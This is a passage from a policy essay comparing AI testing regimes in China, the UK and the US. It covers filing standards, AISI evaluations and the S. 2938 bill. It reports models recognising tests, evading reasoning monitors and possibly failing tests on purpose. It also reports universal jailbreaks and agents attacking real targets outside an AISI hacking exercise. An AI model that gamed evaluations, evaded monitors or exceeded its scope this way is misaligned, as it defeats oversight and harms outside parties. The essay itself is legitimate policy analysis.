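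Anyone offering a public service that could influence opinion, which in practice means most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company tests the service itself or hires an outside firm. It then sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. If provincial officials are satisfied, they pass the file to the national office, which reviews it and can also test the model. A company that builds a product on somebody else's approved model can use a simpler registration process.

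A company may not open a service until it has completed the filing. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public only on August 31, 2023, once it had clearance. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the process by the end of 2024.

### The test and its numbers

The measures do not describe the test, but a national standards committee did in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. That document became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

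The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the country's image and the promotion of terrorism. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialized uses such as medicine. The company has to build banks of test questions, draw random samples from them and reach fixed marks. These are the minimum requirements:

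| Part of the test | Size of bank | Sample | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5 percent |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
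| Training data, checked by software | None | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |

A model could do well on the second row by refusing every question about politics, so the third row requires the company to show that the model also answers ordinary questions about sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Companies must also screen each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful.

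Developers know exactly what they have to achieve under the standard, unlike under Article 55 or SB 1047. But an average score can hide a serious weakness. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the standard requires at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. If a risk has only 50, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, so a model could answer all 25 unacceptably and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test partly makes up for this because it covers the same two groups of risks separately.

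A pass mark of 90 percent would make no sense for catastrophic risks. If a chatbot occasionally makes a forbidden political remark, officials can remove the remark and correct the model. But a model that gave one user in ten usable instructions for a pathogen would pass and still be extremely dangerous.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese rules

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, autonomous hacking or loss of control. The 2024 version did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it included no questions, samples or passing marks for that instruction.

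Chinese officials have since paid more attention to these dangers. The same standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later, which discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

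A comprehensive AI law has moved more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On November 3, 2026, the national planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026). Such standards could apply to training and internal use, which the filing system does not cover. That would be a larger change than adding weapons questions to the existing test, but the announcement is still far from a draft law.

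### Criticisms of the Chinese system

The most obvious criticism of China's system is that it is mainly a tool of censorship. A model passes only if it avoids opinions that the Communist Party forbids, which makes it less truthful on many subjects. Defenders answer that the standard also covers discrimination, privacy and inaccuracy, and that every country restricts some content. Both points are true, but the standard puts political content first and requires the most thorough testing for it.

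American opponents of testing mandates could cite China to argue that a government able to block a release for safety reasons could also block one for political reasons. That risk is real, but its size depends on how broadly the law is written. A law limited to named physical dangers, such as help making a nerve agent, gives officials much less room for political decisions than one that protects a country's image.

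Companies also complain that the review is opaque. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process had taken months. The published numbers make a company's own test predictable, but the officials who test the model afterwards don't have to follow them. Still, hundreds of services passed in less than a year and a half, so filing has not kept Chinese companies from releasing products. This also shows that a government can require tests before release at scale, at least when they are cheap and much of the work can be automated. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen takes far longer and needs scarce specialists.

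### Why these mandates passed

In Europe, attention to AI surged while a bill was already going through the legislature. The Commission had spent two years defending it, the committees had their negotiators, and the coming election set a deadline. Supporters of testing only had to add a chapter, as Representative Chapman and his colleagues did with the drug bill in 1938, after the elixir deaths. If the Commission had started from nothing in 2023, France, Germany and Italy might well have kept binding duties out of the first draft. Using an existing bill also had drawbacks, because supporters had to accept a text that left companies to judge risk, and enforcement began more than two and a half years after the December 2023 deal.

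China's regulators could extend rules they already enforced, without having to assemble a majority or overcome a filibuster or veto. Companies and other agencies still had some influence. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final version replaced this with a provision that companies take effective measures to improve accuracy. The bargaining took three months and concerned how strict the rules would be, since the government had already decided to have them.

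Kingdon's theory fits both cases in one respect, because each government used a proposal it had prepared before the public became interested. Those earlier proposals also shaped the tests. The AI Act grew out of European product-safety law, under which manufacturers commonly assess their own products and regulators step in later. Article 55 works in much the same way. China put its internet censor in charge, and the resulting test examines content. An American mandate would probably also reflect the agency that ran it, so the choice between a standards body, a security agency and a new regulator may matter as much as the wording of the duty to test.

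## The United Kingdom: government testing without a law

Britain has one of the world's leading government testers of frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law requires developers to give it their models. The Labour Party promised binding rules before it won the election of July 2024 with a majority of 174 in the House of Commons. A British government with that kind of majority can pass almost any bill, because it faces no filibuster or veto and the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. Yet by the end of November 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

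### What companies promised at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. His government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains. At the summit, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Sunak set up AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, to do Britain's share of the testing. He did not want a law yet, and a week before the summit he had asked how anyone could write sensible laws about something they didn't fully understand.

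The agreement had no penalties and did not specify how much access companies had to give. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any companies that had refused. Outsiders could hardly check for themselves, because AISI at first kept its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation, according to the industry association techUK (2024).

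In August 2025 Time magazine reported that Google had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it that March. Sixty members of the two houses of Parliament signed a letter of protest. They could do little else, because no law required the testing and Google had at worst broken a promise.

### Labour's pledge and the delays

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers said only that they would seek to establish suitable legislation, and they listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

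In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

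In June the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed again, by at least a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover how AI companies use copyrighted work, over which the government was fighting the House of Lords and much of the music, film and publishing industries. A testing duty for a handful of companies therefore had to wait until the much larger dispute over copyright was settled. A new session of Parliament began in 2026, but Heaton (2026) reported in September, in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, that the government had still not introduced a bill.

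Concern about economic growth was the government's most persistent reason for hesitating to legislate. In a House of Lords debate on June 4, 2026, one speaker said the government "fears impeding growth" and cites Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also noted that ministers were willing to legislate on cybersecurity.

The growth argument is not very convincing against the bill that Labour had promised. That bill would have covered almost no British startups, only a few rich companies, most of which were already letting AISI test their models. The argument is stronger when applied to investment, because an American company that disliked British rules could release its models later in Britain or build its next data center in another country.

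### The campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a London nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried to persuade parliamentarians one at a time. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 of them. By December, according to the Guardian, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. They made up about 7 percent of the nearly 1,500 members of the two houses. That is impressive for a small group after about a year, but signing a statement is easy for a politician and does not commit anyone to a particular text.

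When MPs debated AI safety on December 10, 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, argued that Britain needed broader regulation and more means of enforcing it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 gave the campaign a real incident to cite. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

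Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It makes 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to answer them, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

Advocates of frontier testing could cite the report, but it is mostly about other harms, such as sexualized deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and facial recognition in public. The committee wants a law for the whole AI supply chain, with bans on the most dangerous uses and lighter rules for the rest. Such a law would be closer to the EU's AI Act than to Labour's pledge, and it would take longer to write and draw objections from more industries.

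A second committee came much closer to proposing a testing mandate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in British rules, including AISI's lack of any legal right to see a model. The law does not require independent verification of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, or incident reporting. The government has no power to halt a deployment, and controls on internal use and training are insufficient. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, so the pressure came from the government's own side.

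### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, had just received a letter from AISI when he answered questions on AI from senior MPs on November 30. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quoted AISI as saying that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this is speeding up development. AISI also believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the national cybersecurity center had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

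His answer was international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
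- Independent experts can check how developers manage risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but he did not propose to compel them. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that he had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

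There is a reasonable case for that order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and only their own governments can easily control what they do during training. A British law would mainly affect what they sell in Britain, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot make law. Even if its members agreed on the third guardrail, Britain would still need a statute before an expert could insist on seeing a model. Passing it first would also make it easier to ask other countries to do the same.

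Burnham might reply that his government doesn't yet know what the statute should contain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

This probably also best explains why Britain has no such law. In Kingdon's terms, Britain had a recognized problem and, from 2024, a very favorable political situation. But Labour came to power with a sentence in its manifesto and no bill. New York and Illinois could copy California's text, and the European Parliament could add a chapter to a bill already before it. British ministers had to write a bill from scratch, and with each delay they found new subjects to include and new reasons to worry about Washington. Backbenchers could not legislate in their place, because the government controls most of the time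 in the Commons.

Downs thought that agencies founded during a surge of public interest were its most durable result, and AISI has outlasted two prime ministers. But AISI's success may have contributed to the lack of a law, because a respected testing body that usually gets the models it asks for makes a law seem less urgent.

### What AISI does with a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, according to its account of its first year. Developers usually give it access shortly before release. Because it is part of the government, it can use secret intelligence to design its tests. It looks for the dangers described at the start. Most of the published numbers concern hacking, biology and safeguards.

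In April 2026, for example, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network it had built. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result does not prove that the model could take over a well-protected company.

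The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, based on tests of more than 30 models, shows how fast such results change. The last row of the table comes from a later comparison by the institute.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks that models complete | Just over 10 percent, early 2024 | 50 percent, 2025 |
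| Tasks a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5 percent, 2023 | 60 percent, 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat a model's safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, for a model released six months later |
| How far leading open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, 2026 |

The encouraging result in the third row is partly due to outside testing, which finds weaknesses that developers can then repair. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But in every system it tested for the 2025 report, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on a whole range of harmful requests.

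In September 2026 AISI lost its early access to new models when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second model in a month that it had not submitted (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House reversed its decision in October, after 17 days.

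The episode shows how fragile voluntary access is, but a British statute might not have prevented it. If Britain had required access to the models and Washington had asked the companies to withhold them, the companies would have had to defy one of the governments or postpone their British releases.

### Can the tests bear legal weight?

The main technical objection to testing mandates is that the tests are not good enough for a law to depend on. People who take the dangers of AI very seriously make this argument too, and the evidence for it grew stronger in 2026.

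One problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. A simulated office may be too tidy, or a chance to misbehave too convenient, and a model that notices may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two findings are worse together than either is alone, because a model's written reasoning is one of the main places where testers look for signs that it has recognized a test.

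Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research, a London testing company, received an early version of the model less than two weeks before release. The model remarked so frequently on probably being in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real inclinations without substantial further work, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

This problem mostly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it believed the exercise was a test. Failing does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because a model that recognizes a test could fail it deliberately.

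Testers can also miss an ability when the model isn't deceiving them. Results depend on the tools they give the model, the number of attempts they allow and the computing they pay for. In the Mythos Preview evaluation, results were still improving at the largest amount of computing AISI allowed. A criminal group or a foreign government might spend more, and would have months to experiment.

A clean result also cannot prove that a model is safe. AISI told Burnham in a letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. If the law treated a pass as proof of safety, a company could cite the pass in court after a disaster, and customers might take fewer precautions.

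A test before release may come too late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model.

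Testing can itself do harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking evaluations. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against targets outside the exercise. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. If British law had required those tests before every release, AISI would have had to choose between delaying new models for weeks and running tests it considered unsafe.

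### What a mandate would add

Supporters of mandates reply that the tests are poor partly because they are voluntary. A law could entitle outside evaluators to the deeper access described in the EU's code, a fixed number of weeks for testing, and access to models during development. These would help with the problems above. For instance, testers who can examine a model's internal workings don't have to rely only on what it writes to judge whether it has recognized a test.

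The argument that testing must be mandatory to be well funded is weaker. Even with no law requiring tests, Burnham's government put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools and hospitals. A levy on developers would be more dependable than a budget that ministers can cut, but Parliament could fund AISI properly without making tests compulsory.

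AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop best practice with the industry, which could later inform formal standards. It depends on companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to take this position. But compulsion may also have drawbacks. Developers who now volunteer information might start sending it through their lawyers, and might run only the tests the law requires.

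Still, the objection to present tests is mainly a reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety. A failed test is much better evidence than a pass. If testers get a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, or watch it break out of a sealed network, the result matters even if the next model passes the same test by luck or deceit. A law could therefore give AISI a right of access and let ministers stop a release when AISI finds a serious danger, without giving the developer legal protection for a clean result. Such a law would still miss dangers, and ministers would have to decide how serious a finding must be before they act. Labour has not managed to settle that kind of question since 2024.

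## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: federal testing as a condition of release

On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give the American government a legal right to examine frontier models, which AISI lacks in Britain. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing a frontier model, but the model would not have to pass the tests.

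### What the bill requires

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sets no minimum cost or revenue, so it would fully cover well-funded companies with few sales, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This clause adds little to Congress's existing power to amend the law, because a joint resolution faces the same obstacles as a bill, including the filibuster. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* nonetheless presents the clause as a way to keep the threshold current as developers learn to do more with less computing.

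Anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use would have to take part in the program and hand over, on request, whatever the secretary needs to run the program. That could include the model's code, training data, weights (the trained parameters) and design details. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model, and releasing it as open source would count as deployment. The fine for violating any of these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

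S. 2938 doesn't define "substantially modifies" or set a minimum size or cost for the modification, so a startup that adapts a large open-weight model for its customers might have to enroll. SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning itself was very large and expensive.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Its testers would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these incidents include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives its designers or operators. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets.

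Some definitions are very loose. Loss of control includes any case in which a system operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which describes many ordinary software faults. The list only determines what the testers study, so this flaw is less serious than it would be if an incident triggered a penalty. The item on labor markets is harder to defend. A model's effect on wages depends on which employers buy it and how they use it, so no laboratory test can predict it.

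The testers would have to try to get past a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. They would then give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The plan would also cover ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and the secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

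### Taking part without passing

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no safety criteria and gives nobody the job of approving a release, but some summaries made it sound stronger. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said developers could not offer a model to consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment". The press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), is closer to the text. It describes a duty to "submit product information" before deployment.

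Section 4(b) of the bill bans deployment unless the developer "is in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires only that developers take part in the testing program and hand over materials. The bill doesn't define taking part. The program must "offer" tests, but it has no deadline for finishing them, and developers don't have to wait for the results. A company that enrolled and answered every request could apparently release its model while the tests were still going on. Even the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell a drug if officials didn't respond, gave officials a fixed period in which to refuse.

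The following hypothetical cases show how the rules would work:

| What the developer does | Result under S. 2938 |
|---|---|
| Releases a model without taking part and keeps it on sale for 90 days | A fine of at least $90 million |
| Takes part, learns that the model can help make a nerve agent, and releases it the next day | No violation |
| Takes part but refuses a valid request for the weights | At least $1 million a day, and no release until it complies |
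| Takes part and uses an unreleased model internally | No violation, whatever the tests find |
| Trains a model for later sale without taking part | At least $1 million a day, even before release |

The $90 million in the first case is 90 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Biometric Update expected such fines to deter even the largest companies. That is plausible for most of them, but for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a year of minimum fines would be less than 2 percent of revenue.

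The ban does not cover internal use, because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. In a favorable analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The bill does count a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could request information about an unreleased model. But officials would first have to know that the model existed, and they could not stop the company from using it.

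The bill also sets no start date for its ban, so the ban would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. Read literally, it would make every release of a frontier model illegal until the program existed. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, and Congress could solve the problem by adding a start date.

Requiring participation rather than a pass fits the bill's stated purpose of giving Congress test data on which to base later rules. It also spares officials from setting a passing mark while testers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe", as *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, put it.

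Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. The bill's text does not let any official veto a release, but officials could delay one by repeatedly requesting more material, because a developer that has not delivered it is out of compliance. The bill limits requests to what the program needs but provides no way to appeal against an excessive one. A deadline for requests, after which the company could release its model, would remove most of this risk.

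### Why the Energy Department?

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It has secure facilities and specialists with the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. A private company can ask its model how to build a nuclear bomb, but it can't check the answer against classified designs. The department also has some of the world's most capable supercomputers.

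Opponents ask why the government needs a second testing body. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which criticizes a later copy of the same program, argues that CAISI is a more natural place for it. CAISI already works with frontier developers and the national laboratories. This is a good argument for having CAISI run the tests of hacking and deception, where nuclear expertise helps little. CAISI could also run the whole program and borrow the department's specialists for the weapons tests.

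But the foundation also objects to compulsion. It calls voluntary testing through CAISI a "healthy equilibrium" and opposes any duty to give trade secrets to the government. Google was late in giving a model to Britain's AISI, which is a reason to doubt that the voluntary arrangement would last.

### Stored weights, missing money and secrecy

A frontier model's weights can represent billions of dollars of research and still fit on a thumb drive. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. If the department kept copies from every leading developer, foreign spies could steal them all from one place. The foundation cites past breaches as reasons to worry about the department's security. Intruders broke in 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the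 non-nuclear components of American nuclear weapons.

The bill lets the secretary request model weights if the program needs them, but it does not require the department to store them. Many tests need only access to a running model. For the others, government testers could work on the developer's own computers. The bill would be better if it said so, since as written it sets no security standard for the material the department collects.

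The bill also provides no new funding, as Coyle (2025) points out in *Review*, and the foundation calls the program an unfunded mandate. Congress could fund it through a separate spending bill. Otherwise, the department would have to take people and money from other work to find testers within 90 days. Developers don't have to wait for results, so a shortage of testers would probably lead to untested releases more than to delays.

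Coyle also worries that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing companies' submissions with other agencies or releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. That act already exempts trade secrets and classified material, so sharing between agencies is the more realistic concern.

The public might learn very little because the bill requires no publication. The developer gets the report on its model, and Congress gets the annual plan. Yet Hawley's office promised "real transparency", and Blumenthal said the program would give the public the information it needs, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Officials have good reason to keep correct answers about nerve agents secret, but they could safely publish a short statement of which dangers they tested for and whether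 they found any.

Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has urged legislators to combine testing with reports of harm after release, since tests will miss some risks. S. 2938 has a long list of adverse incidents, but developers would not have to report one unless the department asked, even if a model broke into another company's computers.

### Nationalization and licensing

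The most controversial clause concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work autonomously for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape human control. If such AI seems likely to emerge, the program must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The department could propose nationalization, but the bill gives it no power to take over a company, and Congress would have to grant that power in another law. Reason misread the clause when it wrote that Hawley wanted developers to submit their models "for potential nationalization" before they could get permission to sell them.

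Hawley and Blumenthal defend the clause by arguing that the government should think about extreme scenarios, and MIRI praises them for taking superintelligence seriously. It is better to study a drastic measure before an emergency than during one, but Congress can commission such a study without a testing law. Including it in this bill adds nothing to the tests and makes the bill harder to support for anyone who dislikes government ownership.

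Critics also expect the program to grow into licensing. Coyle calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme," says it is certain to become active regulation, and notes that the bill does not prohibit the department from regulating. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, lists the certification and licensing provisions among its concerns about the later copy. However, the bill only has the secretary recommend licensing requirements, and an agency needs Congress to give it the power to license.

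The critics are probably right that the program would lead toward permanent oversight. The sponsors openly intend it to prepare for that, and officials who have tested models for several years are unlikely to recommend ending the tests. American drug law grew similarly between 1938 and 1962. The seven-year limit would at least force Congress to decide whether to continue the program.

Rejecting the bill would not rule out licensing either. LawAI argues that the Commerce Department created a de facto licensing regime without a new statute when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable. In practice, the order required the company to end public access to the model. LawAI concludes that Congress urgently needs to create a legal framework. That is a good argument for legislation, but S. 2938 would not have prevented the order, because the bill does not limit the government's existing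 export powers.

### From introduction to the letter of September 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had sponsored a moratorium on state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) notes that the Senate rejected the moratorium that summer. Cruz still wanted federal rules that would prevent a patchwork of state laws, but S. 2938 has no clause preempting state laws. The White House was also warning that regulation could hamper competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

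As of June 2026, the committee had taken no recorded action on the bill since its referral, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That member, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, joined in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it.

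The same week, Blackburn released a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. She had been working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). Title VI of the draft copies S. 2938 almost word for word, including the daily fine and the nationalization clause (Senator Blackburn's office, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*). The draft would also close the timing gap by starting the ban after the program was due to open, because most of the act would take effect 180 days after enactment, according to Senator Blackburn's office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

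Inclusion in Blackburn's draft connected the testing program to the White House but also brought it many more opponents. The draft would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It would also declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, and require audits for political bias. Two days after the draft's release, the White House published its own framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Foundation for American Innovation saw "significant tension" between the two.

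In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites and other systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their original bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

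At a hearing on September 30, Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, while Hawley presented plans for a different remedy, a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the other Republicans present mostly stayed closer to President Trump's position, especially on the need to compete with China. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, which would go beyond S. 2938. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it did not endorse S. 2938.

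Hawley held the hearing in a Homeland Security subcommittee, which could not send the bill to the full Senate because the bill is before the Commerce Committee. In October the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, presented her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. S. 2938 will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then.

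### Why a ready bill was not enough

Like the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon describes, Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill ready almost a year before the hacks of 2026 provided a strong example of the problem, and it had sponsors from both parties. But the bill had not gone through the bargaining that usually comes before passage. Copeland and Kefauver had each worked for years before a drug disaster helped their bills. S. 2938 had not had a committee vote, and neither sponsor controlled the committee that could hold one.

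The bill also offered its opponents nothing in return. OpenAI, for example, wants required federal evaluations to come with preemption of state laws on frontier safety. S. 2938 would add a federal program while leaving developers subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Adding preemption might win over some companies and Republicans, but it could lose the support of Democrats who want to keep the state laws.

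The bill needs many more Republican supporters. Even if every Democratic senator voted to end a filibuster, about 13 Republicans would have to join them to reach 60 votes. President Trump could then veto the bill, and in September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax".

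## The White House order of June 2026: voluntary testing before release

While the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was in committee, the executive branch expanded its testing of frontier models, which no law required. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and states that it creates no licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models.

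### Biden's reporting duty and its repeal

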